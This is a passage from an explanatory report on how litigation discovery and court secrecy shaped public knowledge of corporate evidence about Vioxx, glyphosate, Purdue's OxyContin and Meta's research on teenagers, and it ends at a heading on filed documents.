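The Vioxx documents came out after the main scientific question had been answered. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because a randomised trial, APPROVe, showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The VIGOR memo emerged a year later, and the studies of ghostwriting and the Alzheimer's deaths appeared in 2008. Doctors would know about the risk even if the internal emails had stayed secret, but the documents show why it took so long for Merck to acknowledge it and for the medical literature to reflect it.

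Glyphosate has no equivalent of APPROVe, because a randomized trial that exposed people to weedkiller for years to see whether they developed cancer would be unethical. IARC relied on evidence that it judged limited in people and sufficient in animals. The EPA and European regulators reviewed much of the same research, along with more of the manufacturers' unpublished studies, and concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. They disagree with IARC partly because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, whereas regulators also consider the amounts that people are likely to encounter.

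Later research hasn't settled whether glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A 2018 study of about 54,000 licensed pesticide applicators in the US found no clear link. A 2019 analysis pooled this study with earlier ones and estimated that the most heavily exposed people had a 41 per cent higher risk, but most of the earlier studies had asked people who already had cancer to remember which chemicals they had used.

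If Monsanto secretly wrote a review saying that Roundup is safe, a careful reader should give the review little weight and go back to the underlying studies. Discounting the review leaves less support for safety, but it doesn't add evidence that Roundup causes cancer, and the conclusion of a ghostwritten paper can still be correct.

The closest thing to hidden hazard research in the Monsanto Papers is the work of James Parry, a British toxicologist whom the company consulted in 1999. He thought glyphosate might damage genetic material and recommended further tests. A Monsanto scientist wrote to colleagues that the company wasn't going to do the studies Parry suggested, though the company has since said it did most of them. Parry's work is more relevant than the question of who wrote a review because he assessed the chemical itself. But his report raised a concern to test and doesn't show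 that Roundup gave anyone lymphoma.

In 2018 Chhabria wrote that the evidence as a whole seemed "too equivocal" for a firm conclusion that glyphosate causes the disease, but he let the plaintiffs' experts testify because a jury could reasonably believe them. He then divided the first federal trial, brought by Edwin Hardeman of California, into two parts. The six jurors heard mainly scientific evidence and had to decide whether Roundup had caused Hardeman's cancer before they heard most of the evidence about Monsanto's conduct. In March 2019 they decided that it had, and then awarded him about $80 million, which Chhabria later cut to about $25 million. They reached the first verdict without seeing most of the emails, so anger about ghostwriting is unlikely to explain it. But that verdict concerned only one man's illness, and scientists still dispute the evidence.

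### The Supreme Court's ruling in Durnell

Lawsuits like those that produced the Monsanto Papers are now much harder to bring. John Durnell, a Missouri man with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, had won $1.25 million from Monsanto because Roundup's label didn't warn of cancer. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court threw out that verdict. It held, by seven votes to two, that federal pesticide law prevents states from requiring a label warning that the EPA hasn't required, and that a jury's verdict for failure to warn counts as such a requirement (Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The Court sent the case back to the Missouri Court of Appeals (U.S. Supreme Court, *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell*, 2026).

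The justices were interpreting a labelling law, and RFD-TV's *Supreme Court Backs Federal Pesticide Label Authority Nationwide* notes that they did not declare glyphosate safe. Experts cited in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) say the ruling could still weaken tens of thousands of pending cases. Other claims, such as defective design, may survive. The law firm Dechert expects the same reasoning to apply to some other products whose labels federal law controls, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics.

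If federal law bars a claim by someone like Ruth Keller, a judge can dismiss it before discovery starts, even if the manufacturer's files would support it. Monsanto argued in 2016 that federal law barred Hardeman's claims, and Chhabria rejected the argument. If the Supreme Court's rule had applied then, he would probably have dismissed the claims about Roundup's label before any plaintiff's lawyer could ask for the emails.

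## What did Purdue know about OxyContin abuse, and why did it take so long to come out?

Lawyers suing over the painkiller OxyContin had many internal records from its maker, Purdue, by 2004, but most of them stayed secret until 2016 or later. OxyContin is a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone. Purdue was owned by the Sackler family and sold the drug as lasting 12 hours.

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995. Trials had shown that it was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six hours, but an FDA reviewer had written, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." Purdue had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive or harder to abuse than other painkillers, as the company admitted in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007) that it signed when it pleaded guilty to a federal crime.

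The FDA approved a label for OxyContin saying that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Meier (2018) explains in *Origins of an Epidemic* that this was a theory that drug abusers, who want a quick hit, would find a slow-release drug less appealing. The slow release works only if they swallow the tablet whole, because crushing it releases 12 hours' worth of oxycodone at once. In its own test, Purdue crushed a 10 mg tablet, mixed it with water and drew about 68 per cent of the drug into a syringe. But its sales representatives told some doctors that OxyContin was harder to extract for injection.

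### What Purdue learned and what it told others

Purdue already sold MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet, so it had early evidence about whether slow release deterred abusers. The entries below come from the agreed statement, Meier's account of a 2006 memo by federal prosecutors, and company emails quoted in a complaint by the Massachusetts Attorney General.

| | What people at Purdue learned | What Purdue told others |
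|---|---|---|
| 1996 | A company scientist tells several Sacklers that drug users online discuss MS Contin as a source of morphine | From the launch, sales representatives tell some doctors that OxyContin is less addictive than faster-acting opioids |
| 1997 | Robert Kaiko, OxyContin's inventor, warns Richard Sackler that oxycodone products are "still among the most abused opioids in the U.S." | Staff decide not to correct doctors who wrongly think oxycodone is weaker than morphine |
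| 1998 | A Canadian study finds that a $1 MS Contin tablet sells for up to $40 on the street, the highest price of any prescription opioid | Purdue doesn't send the study to the FDA or tell its sales representatives about it |
| 1999 | Richard Sackler, now president, hears about chat rooms where people describe snorting OxyContin | Representatives show some doctors misleading graphs and say the drug has less potential for abuse |
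| 2000 | The head of marketing recalls hearing about MS Contin abuse "all the time and from everywhere" | 2001: the medical chief, Paul Goldenheim, testifies that for four years "we did not hear of any particular problem" |

In January 1996 Purdue told the FDA that it had deleted a claim from its launch advertising that OxyContin gave "fewer peaks and valleys" in the blood than ordinary oxycodone. But in December 1998 a pharmacist hired by Purdue taught all its district sales managers much the same claim, using a graph that didn't show the company's trial data.

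The records from 1996 to 1998 are mostly about MS Contin, which was also a slow-release drug. They show that Purdue had good reason to doubt the theory on OxyContin's label that slow release made a drug less likely to be abused, but they don't prove that Purdue knew people were abusing OxyContin. Purdue told Meier that it didn't have to give the FDA the Canadian study, and that its results weren't significant because everyone knew morphine could be abused.

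By 1999 Purdue had evidence about OxyContin itself. Prosecutors found 117 sales-visit notes from 1997 to 1999 containing the words "street value", "crush" or "snort". That isn't many for a company with 771 sales representatives in 1999, and it doesn't show how common abuse was. But executives were also hearing about robberies and arrests. After police arrested a Florida doctor, one executive proposed a crisis plan. Michael Friedman, a senior executive, replied that this "has not been a repetitive pattern or something new".

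Purdue has maintained, and its executives told Congress, that it didn't learn of growing abuse until early 2000, when the US attorney in Maine issued an alert. Goldenheim's testimony is hard to reconcile with the emails, though the executives may have thought the earlier reports were isolated.

### The withdrawal data

Purdue also had evidence about withdrawal, the symptoms people get when they stop taking an opioid. The company had funded a study of people with osteoarthritis who took scheduled breaks from low doses of OxyContin. In February 1999 a British affiliate sent Purdue a list of eight patients whose symptoms during the study might have been withdrawal. The affiliate warned that the count could be too high, because returning pain can also make people restless and anxious, but thought it safer to report too many cases than too few.

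A medical journal published the study in March 2000. Purdue employees had helped draft the article, which stated that nobody had reported "withdrawal syndrome" as an adverse event during the breaks. It concluded that patients on less than 60 mg a day could stop without tapering the dose. Purdue sent the article to its whole sales force.

In February 2001, another internal review listed eleven patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether to write up the findings or whether doing so would "add to the current negative press". A supervisor replied, "I would not write it up at this point." By the end of June, Purdue had given its representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

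All this became public with the 2007 guilty plea, but the article is still in the literature, with 247 citations. Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'* reports that the journal refused to retract it in 2026. One author, Roy Fleischmann, had told a grand jury that he hadn't received all the relevant information. He supported retraction in July 2026 but later called the article "100% accurate". The sentence about withdrawal syndrome may well be literally true, but the advice that followed from it is the bigger problem, because the doctors it was meant for didn't know about the other patients.

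### West Virginia seals its evidence

In 2001, West Virginia became the first state to sue Purdue. Purdue produced thousands of pages under a protective order, and the state filed some of them in court to argue against dismissal. In 2004, Judge Booker Stephens ruled that this evidence could convince a jury, but he left it sealed. Purdue settled almost immediately afterward for $10 million.

State law required Stephens to weigh the public interest before sealing the evidence and to record his reasons. According to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), he did neither. He explained that both sides had asked him to seal it. The state's chief deputy attorney general said the state had agreed to the seal to get the documents without a long court fight. At least 16 other judges, without explaining why, let lawyers seal Purdue's documents in lawsuits filed between 2001 and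 2007.

The sealed evidence in West Virginia mainly concerned how long the drug lasted. OxyContin often wore off before 12 hours, leaving patients in pain or withdrawal until the next tablet, a cycle that can foster addiction. When doctors complained, sales representatives told them to prescribe larger doses. Stephens's ruling, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OxyContin Files*, found that Purdue could have tested the drug at eight-hour intervals "but did not". Purdue has replied that the FDA approved OxyContin as a 12-hour drug.

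A lawyer and an expert witness tried to get the evidence to people outside the litigation. Philip Thomas, who represented a Mississippi nurse in another case, received more than 250 boxes of documents from Purdue and asked to show the FDA 21 of the documents. Purdue said they were trade secrets, and in 2010 a federal judge agreed. The company later told Reuters that it had given the FDA "all or most" of them. In 2012 David Egilman, a doctor and expert witness, asked a Massachusetts court to release evidence from a state investigation. He withdrew the request when the judge seemed hostile, because he feared that losing would set a bad precedent.

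### The prosecutors' memo and the 2007 plea

Federal prosecutors in Virginia had spent four years investigating Purdue with tools that private plaintiffs lack, including a grand jury. In September 2006 they sent their superiors in Washington a memo of about 120 pages recommending felony charges, including conspiracy to defraud the United States, against Friedman, Goldenheim and the company's top lawyer, Howard Udell.

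Senior Justice Department officials met Purdue's defence lawyers and declined to support those charges. In May 2007 a Purdue company admitted one felony, misbranding OxyContin "with the intent to defraud or mislead". The three executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour that didn't require proof that they had known about the deception, and they didn't admit knowing about it. The company and the executives paid a total of $634.5 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007).

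The plea exposed the extraction test and the withdrawal data, among other things, but it was vague about when Purdue knew of the abuse. According to the agreed statement, employees had received reports of abuse in different communities "by March 2000", which is consistent with the company's own story. The prosecutors' memo contained evidence that Purdue knew earlier, but this was not public until Meier published details in 2018. *JUST UNSEALED* (Posner, 2020) released a separate six-page memo from October 2006 that also recommended felony charges.

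A trial would have made the evidence public and let the defence test it. Goldenheim's lawyer, Andrew Good, said prosecutors had brought no charge of false testimony or concealment "because none of that happened". The US attorney in charge, John Brownlee, later testified that the misdemeanour charges were appropriate, but a former drug enforcement official said Brownlee felt "outgunned" by Purdue's lawyers once Washington had ruled out the larger case.

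### Kentucky agrees to destroy its copies

Kentucky refused to join a settlement with Purdue in 2007 and sued instead. Over eight years it obtained 17 million pages of documents and questioned Richard Sackler under oath. The state settled in December 2015 for $24 million, and Purdue admitted no wrongdoing. *Purdue's secret OxyContin papers should be released, appeals court rules* (Armstrong and Joseph, 2018) reports that the state's attorney general also agreed to destroy the state's copies of the documents.

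Some of the documents survived in a sealed file at the courthouse in Pike County, because lawyers had filed them with the court. The health news site STAT asked the judge to open that file in March 2016, and he agreed in May. Purdue appealed, arguing that they had never been in evidence and that the judge hadn't relied on them to approve the settlement. The appeals court rejected that argument in December 2018. It reasoned that citizens couldn't judge whether the attorney general had settled their claim for enough money unless they could see the court records.

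Richard Sackler's testimony was public by 22 February 2019, when *What Purdue Pharma Could Face Over OxyContin Lawsuits* (Ducharme, 2019) discussed its release. STAT believed it was the only time a member of the Sackler family had been questioned under oath about OxyContin's marketing and addictiveness. ProPublica's *What you should know about Richard Sackler's long-sought deposition* noted that the video and hundreds of other documents were still sealed. The state's Supreme Court refused to hear Purdue's appeal in August 2019.

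WUKY's *Court Lets Purdue Pharma Court Records Be Made Public* (2019) reported that 17 million pages were being shipped. That figure probably came from confusing everything Purdue had produced with the much smaller court file. The Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Kentucky Opioid Litigation Documents* contains 281 documents.

### The leak and the Massachusetts complaint

Meanwhile, someone had leaked sealed records to the Los Angeles Times, which published an investigation of Purdue's 12-hour claim in 2016. Stephens then began giving the West Virginia evidence to news organisations that asked for it. One batch showed that the state's employee health plan had tried early on to restrict OxyContin, and that Purdue paid rebates to the company managing the plan's drug benefits to prevent restrictions (AJMC's *Report WVa Health Officials Thwarted in Effort to Slow OxyContin Epidemic*). But the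 file of a separate West Virginia class action was still sealed in January 2021 (Mountain State Spotlight's *For 20 years Purdue Pharma has kept OxyContin records sealed*, 2021).

In 2018 Massachusetts became the first state to sue members of the Sackler family by name. Its lawyers had obtained many of Purdue's documents through the coordinated proceeding in Ohio, where Judge Dan Polster was managing nearly 2,000 opioid lawsuits under strict secrecy rules. Purdue therefore asked the Massachusetts judge, Janet Sanders, to keep hundreds of passages in the state's complaint redacted until the Ohio court had cleared them. She refused. Polster was unhappy with her decision but concluded he had no power to overrule her, and the full complaint became public at the end of January 2019.

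It quoted emails showing how closely the family was involved. In 1997, staff considered selling OxyContin in some countries without narcotics controls. When Kaiko warned that people would probably abuse it, Richard Sackler asked a colleague, "How substantially would it improve your sales?" In 2001, after reports of deaths, he wrote that "we have to hammer on the abusers in every way possible."

The complaint also described one quarter of 2007, after the plea, in which Purdue received 572 reports of possible abuse or illegal diversion of its opioids and completed 21 field inquiries.

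A complaint is one side's case, and this one contains mistakes. It misquotes the end date of the fraud in the agreed statement as June 2000 instead of June 2001, and calls the period "more than six years" when it was five and a half. But it cites each email by date and page number, so readers can check the quotations as the originals become public. Purdue Pharma (2019) called the release an attempt to "single out Purdue" and try the case in the court of public opinion. The Sacklers have denied wrongdoing. Richard Sackler and a family spokesman declined to comment to Meier on the prosecutors' memo, which did not accuse any family member of a crime.

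### The second guilty plea and the bankruptcy

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and pleaded guilty to federal crimes again in 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice charged that between 2007 and 2018 it marketed opioids to prescribers it had good reason to believe were diverting them, while telling the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had effective controls. It also paid doctors kickbacks. In April 2026 a judge imposed $5.5 billion in fines and penalties (Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026)). The Justice Department expects to collect only $225 million of that, so that more money can go to other creditors (KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026)).

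Purdue's first bankruptcy plan would have protected the Sacklers from civil lawsuits. The US Supreme Court rejected it 5–4 in 2024, holding that bankruptcy law doesn't allow a plan to cancel people's claims against the Sacklers, who weren't bankrupt themselves, without those people's consent. A judge approved a replacement plan in November 2025 while conceding that it "is not perfect". Under that plan, the Sacklers will pay between $6.5 billion and $7 billion over 15 years, according to ElevenFlo's *Purdue Pharma*. About $850 million of the roughly $7.4 billion total is for individuals and families.

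Secrecy continued during the bankruptcy. A creditors' committee asked the court for hundreds of thousands of pages that Purdue and the Sacklers had withheld, but its own filings were so heavily redacted that three news organisations sought access in November 2020. The final settlement, however, will make Purdue's files public.

### Would earlier release have saved lives?

Reuters counted 245,000 overdose deaths in the 12 years between Stephens's ruling and the Los Angeles Times investigation. OxyContin can't have caused all of them, and neither can prescription opioids as a whole, which Meier says killed a little over 200,000 people in two decades. Nobody knows how many of those deaths publication would have prevented. The effect that felony charges in 2006 would have had is also uncertain, though a former drug enforcement official told Meier they "would have been a turning point".

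There is better evidence that OxyContin itself did great harm. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* cites research concluding that the drug's introduction and marketing played a leading role in the rise in overdose deaths. The study also used unsealed Purdue surveys, which suggested that doctors prescribed strong opioids less readily in states that required special triplicate forms, partly because they worried about government oversight. So doctors could be deterred from prescribing the drug, which would probably have reduced deaths, but it is uncertain whether Purdue's emails would have deterred them.

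The 2007 plea suggests, discouragingly, that exposing a company's deception may not reduce its sales. Purdue publicly admitted lying about addiction, yet OxyContin's sales passed $2 billion the following year. People also knew about the abuse long before they saw the emails. In March 2001, a front-page New York Times article linked the drug to at least 120 deaths. Proof that Purdue had known sooner would have made the company harder to believe and easier to punish, but doctors wouldn't have learned much from it about the risk to their patients.

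The dosing evidence was different because doctors and insurers could have acted on it. Purdue relied on its claim that each dose lasted 12 hours to persuade insurers to pay for OxyContin instead of cheaper painkillers. West Virginia's health officials already wanted to restrict the drug. In 2004, evidence that it often wore off early would have given them and insurers elsewhere a strong reason to do so.

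The effect on later lawsuits is easier to see, because many of them cited the Los Angeles Times investigation and the records behind it. Purdue objected that Massachusetts hadn't shown that its conduct caused the deaths in the complaint. The state's main figure was a count of 671 people who had filled a prescription for a Purdue opioid since 2009 and later died of an opioid overdose. Purdue's objection to that figure was fair, since some of those people may have died from a different drug.

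## Does discovery still reach internal research at a technology company?

Most of the revealing Purdue records were emails and memos from before 2008. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a more recent test. Its researchers surveyed users, measured what they saw and discussed the results in internal chats. Since 2022, lawyers for young users, school districts and states have used discovery to obtain much of this material, including a study that Meta stopped and messages about company lawyers editing researchers' slides.

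### From a leak to thousands of lawsuits

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents to the Wall Street Journal, which used them to report in its Facebook Files series that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially among girls. Attorneys general from eight states then led an investigation of Meta, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). In 2023, 29 states sued the company together in federal court, and other states sued in their own courts.

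Private plaintiffs had started earlier. A coordinated federal proceeding on social media and teenagers began in October 2022, and a separate one in Los Angeles brings together cases from California's state courts. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) put the total at thousands of individual plaintiffs and more than a thousand school districts. They are suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap.

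The companies relied on Section 230, a federal law that largely protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs got around much of it by suing over the apps' design, such as endless scrolling, instead of the content. Meta tried to appeal as soon as it lost its Section 230 argument, which could have delayed discovery, but a federal appeals court ruled that it had to wait until the case ended. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that the only other federal appeals court to consider the question reached the same conclusion.

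These plaintiffs had a much better start than Ruth Keller did with her paint stripper. The leak gave them internal evidence before discovery began. The states could investigate before suing and could afford years of litigation. Thousands of identifiable young people said the apps had hurt them, so their lawyers could share costs and reuse much of the evidence across trials.

Meta's employees also typed their immediate reactions into chats, which lawyers can search by keyword instead of reading every page. One document in the District of Columbia's case against Meta has the serial number 1,392,318, which suggests that the company produced well over a million pages.

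### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen studied how people felt after deactivating Facebook, in a project called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta didn't publish the result and called off further work.

The public account of the study comes from a brief by lawyers for the school districts, which became available largely unredacted in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Meta decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. This presumably meant participants had heard bad things about Facebook and expected to feel better without it.

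That objection has some merit, because people in a deactivation study know they have quit and rate their own feelings, so their expectations can affect their answers. But one Meta researcher insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies' silence about their cigarette research.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. But a flawed method is usually a reason to design a better study, and few organisations were better able to design one than Meta.

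The plaintiffs contrast the study with Meta's later statement to Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, says Meta deliberately lied to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The study doesn't prove that Meta lied because, as the plaintiffs describe it, Project Mercury measured the effect of leaving Facebook for a week, which offers little evidence of how much Instagram harms teenage girls. But it shows that Meta could run experiments on the question, and the senators would surely have wanted to know the result.

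When the brief came out, the documents it quoted were still secret. Meta had asked the court to strike them, although Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. He also accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". Readers could not check that accusation or find out how many people took part in the study and how the researchers chose them.

### Two verdicts in two days

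On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of its platforms and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm. The state used evidence from its own undercover investigators on the platforms as well as Meta's files, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). By August the judgment had grown to nearly $1 billion, according to EPIC.

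The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child. During the trial, jurors saw "a steady drip of internal Meta documents" (Dinzeo, 2026, *In US social media trial, Meta's internal records complicate its youth narrative*). They found, ten to two, that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and had failed to warn users. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

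Her lawyers attributed the win to the evidence of what the companies knew. That evidence couldn't settle the scientific dispute over social media addiction, since experts don't agree on how to define it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he didn't believe people could be clinically addicted to social media. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal. Matthew Schettenhelm, a litigation analyst, told Bloomberg Government that this was "probably an exceptionally strong case", because the plaintiffs had chosen it from thousands to go first.

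### What the states showed jurors

The states' federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, with claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would make the final findings herself, with the jury advising her. MLex (2026) describes the documents that the states presented on 25 August, many of which had not come up in the year's earlier trials:

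- Figures showing that teenagers on Instagram saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity about 1.5 times as often as adults, and eating-disorder content 2.5 times as often.
- Survey results showing that only 33 per cent of teenagers had heard of "Take a Break" and 44 per cent of "Quiet Time", two of Instagram's safety tools. Meta had limited how often it told users about such tools, partly "to minimize ecosystem impact".
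- A 2023 document conceding that a strategy based mainly on letting users opt in to the tools had been "ineffective" at reducing problematic use.
- A slide about regulators' orders that read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine."

The figures on harmful content are probably the most useful of these to a parent or regulator because they describe what teenagers saw, though they don't measure how much it hurt them. A lawyer for Colorado said Meta had never made the figures public. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design at Instagram, said he didn't know whether it had. Meta's lawyer responded with a 2023 email in which Instagram's well-being team proposed protections that went beyond what regulators would soon require.

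Meta settled early the next morning. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that the company will pay the states $1.2 billion a year for ten years, plus up to $500 million a year if its rivals adopt similar measures. That comes to as much as $17 billion. Meta denied liability, and the judge entered the agreement as a consent judgment the same day. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, never had to testify in the case.

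The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day by default and blocks the apps overnight unless a parent changes the settings. It also provides for an independent auditor, who will have broad access to company information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) don't include a public archive like the ones tobacco companies had to support. The settlement left the private lawsuits in place, so more documents may emerge from them. The next federal test trial is due in February 2027.

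### Lawyers editing research

The figures on harmful content came up at trial because of a chat among Instagram employees on 7 July 2023. The well-being team was preparing slides for Mosseri and another executive, and at least six company lawyers were editing them. The lawyers removed the figures comparing teenagers with adults and changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it.

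One employee passed on a lawyer's instruction to get the slides "buttoned up" so that they created no "litigation exposure risk" for the two executives. She guessed that the lawyers didn't want a record of what leaders who might have to testify had seen. Another employee wrote that the aim was "to avoid more facebook files".

Fogu testified that the team moved deleted material to later slides, and that the meeting led Meta to create Teen Accounts, a set of protections it launched in 2024. If he is right, the executives may have learned much of what the lawyers had cut. Mosseri called the chat "news to me" and said he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information.

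Before the trial, courts had disagreed about whether Meta's opponents could use such messages. In the District of Columbia's case, Meta produced four documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023. The District's lawyers warned that the documents might be privileged, and Meta demanded them back (a "clawback"). One is probably the Instagram chat, since it has the same date and subject. In two others, researchers relayed advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. The fourth concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms.

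In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ordered Meta to hand over the documents. In her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, she assumed they were privileged. The District argued that Meta had given up the privilege when an executive publicly denied that the company buried research it didn't like. She rejected this argument because the executive hadn't revealed any legal advice.

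But she applied the crime-fraud exception, which had opened thousands of tobacco documents in Minnesota. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability when it was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Probable cause is a fairly low standard, and she said she wasn't deciding whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct.

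In January 2026, two California courts considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice wrote in support of Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The Los Angeles court held that lawyers may advise a company on what to research, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs could still use the research itself.

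The two business groups complain that Williams's reasoning could remove the privilege from almost any advice about reducing legal risk. That criticism is fair, because a lawyer who tells an engineer to stop speculating in emails is also making a future lawsuit harder to win. But the Los Angeles rule also has a serious drawback, because it lets a company's lawyers steer its scientists away from a hazard and keep their reasons secret.

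In July 2026, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals declined to intervene. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2026) summary of the decision, the court found no "clear and indisputable error". That finding doesn't mean the court agreed with Williams.

At the Oakland trial, Gonzalez Rogers avoided the crime-fraud question. The magistrate judge handling discovery disputes had allowed Meta to redact parts of the July 2023 chat as privileged. Gonzalez Rogers overruled him on 25 August because the redacted passages contained business advice from the lawyers, not legal advice. Minnesota had made a similar argument about the tobacco companies' research. This argument may be more useful to future plaintiffs than the crime-fraud exception because it doesn't require a judge to find any sign of wrongdoing.

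But the states did not get the full chat until the second week of the trial, more than three years after the employees wrote it. Meta's lawyer objected strongly, but the case settled the next morning, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. At the settlement hearing, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

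### Did exposure make Meta do less research?

The comment about avoiding "more facebook files" suggests that the Haugen leak made Meta more careful about what its researchers wrote. The comment is one employee's explanation of what the lawyers were doing, but the advice described in the District of Columbia's documents is consistent with it. Those documents all date from after the federal coordinated proceeding began, so the lawyers may have been reacting to the lawsuits as much as to the leak.

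Meta stopped Project Mercury in 2020, a year before the Facebook Files appeared, so the leak can't explain that decision. The well-being team still had detailed figures on harmful content in 2023, so research on teenagers didn't end after the leak either.

Meta responded to Williams's ruling by saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). That doesn't address studies its lawyers may have stopped before they produced findings. Counting any such studies would require comparing what Meta's researchers proposed with what they carried out. Under the Los Angeles ruling, plaintiffs could point out that a study never happened, but the legal advice behind the decision not to do it would stay privileged.

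## How do court secrecy rules keep discovered documents from the public?

Jurors saw Meta's internal documents because some of the lawsuits against the company went to trial, but most cases settle before then. Suppose the two million pages that Ruth Keller's lawyers received include a 2009 memo in which the paint-stripper manufacturer's chief toxicologist describes liver damage in rats. If her case settles, the public's chance of seeing the memo depends mostly on whether a lawyer has filed it with the court.

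### If nobody files the memo

The manufacturer stamps the memo "confidential" before handing it over. It doesn't need permission because the judge has signed a blanket protective order, which covers every document either side stamps unless the other side successfully challenges the stamp. Keller's lawyers can use the memo to prepare her case, but they can't show it to a reporter or a regulator.

Rule 26(c) requires "good cause" for a protective order, which must protect someone from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". The Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery*, a guide for judges, cites rulings that make the company justify secrecy for each document.

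The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a protective order in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). The leader of a small religious group had sued two newspapers for defamation, and the newspapers used discovery to demand the names of the group's donors. A Washington State judge made the group hand over five years of names but, after members described threats and assaults, barred the newspapers from publishing them. The newspapers argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech.

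The justices unanimously disagreed. The newspapers had the names only because a court had forced the group to hand them over, and discovery, unlike a trial, had never been open to the public. The newspapers could still publish the same names if they learned them some other way. Donors who fear attack have a much stronger claim to privacy than a company trying to keep an embarrassing memo private, but courts apply the ruling to both.

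When both sides want a protective order, judges seldom ask whether there is good cause. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to analyse the dockets of 2.2 million federal cases from 2005 to 2014. About 45 per cent of requests for protective orders came from both sides jointly, and judges granted 95 to 97 per cent of these, depending on the year. More than half of the judges who considered at least 25 joint requests never refused one. In 68 per cent of the 300 granted orders that the researchers read, the judge didn't mention good cause. The high approval rate could mean that most requests were reasonable, but it's hard to know if judges don't say what they considered.

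Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a judge must find good cause for secrecy when both parties agree to it. Three require the finding, while two let the judge skip it until somebody challenges the secrecy. The second group includes the Ninth Circuit, which hears many appeals involving technology companies because it covers California and eight other western states. In 1995 the federal judiciary's policymaking body rejected an amendment that would have let the parties' agreement replace good cause in all federal courts.

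Keller's lawyers will probably agree to the order to get the documents sooner, since their duty is to her rather than to the manufacturer's other customers. The parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse who died when her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway, accepted such an order in 2011. Their lawsuit revealed that some people at General Motors had long known about a defective ignition switch, but the order kept the parents from warning other drivers. GM recalled 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, and investigators eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths. Some of those people, including Melton, died before the order, so disclosure could not have prevented all of the deaths. But a former chief counsel of the federal car safety agency said the order had "stymied" the agency, which could otherwise have acted sooner.

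If Keller settles, her lawyers will probably have to return or destroy their copies of the memo. Mahoney's *Countering Secrecy* advises plaintiffs' lawyers to negotiate narrower orders, partly to reduce the work of tracking down those copies. The manufacturer will still have the original, so another customer could sue and request it, but would have to start from the beginning.

### If a lawyer files it

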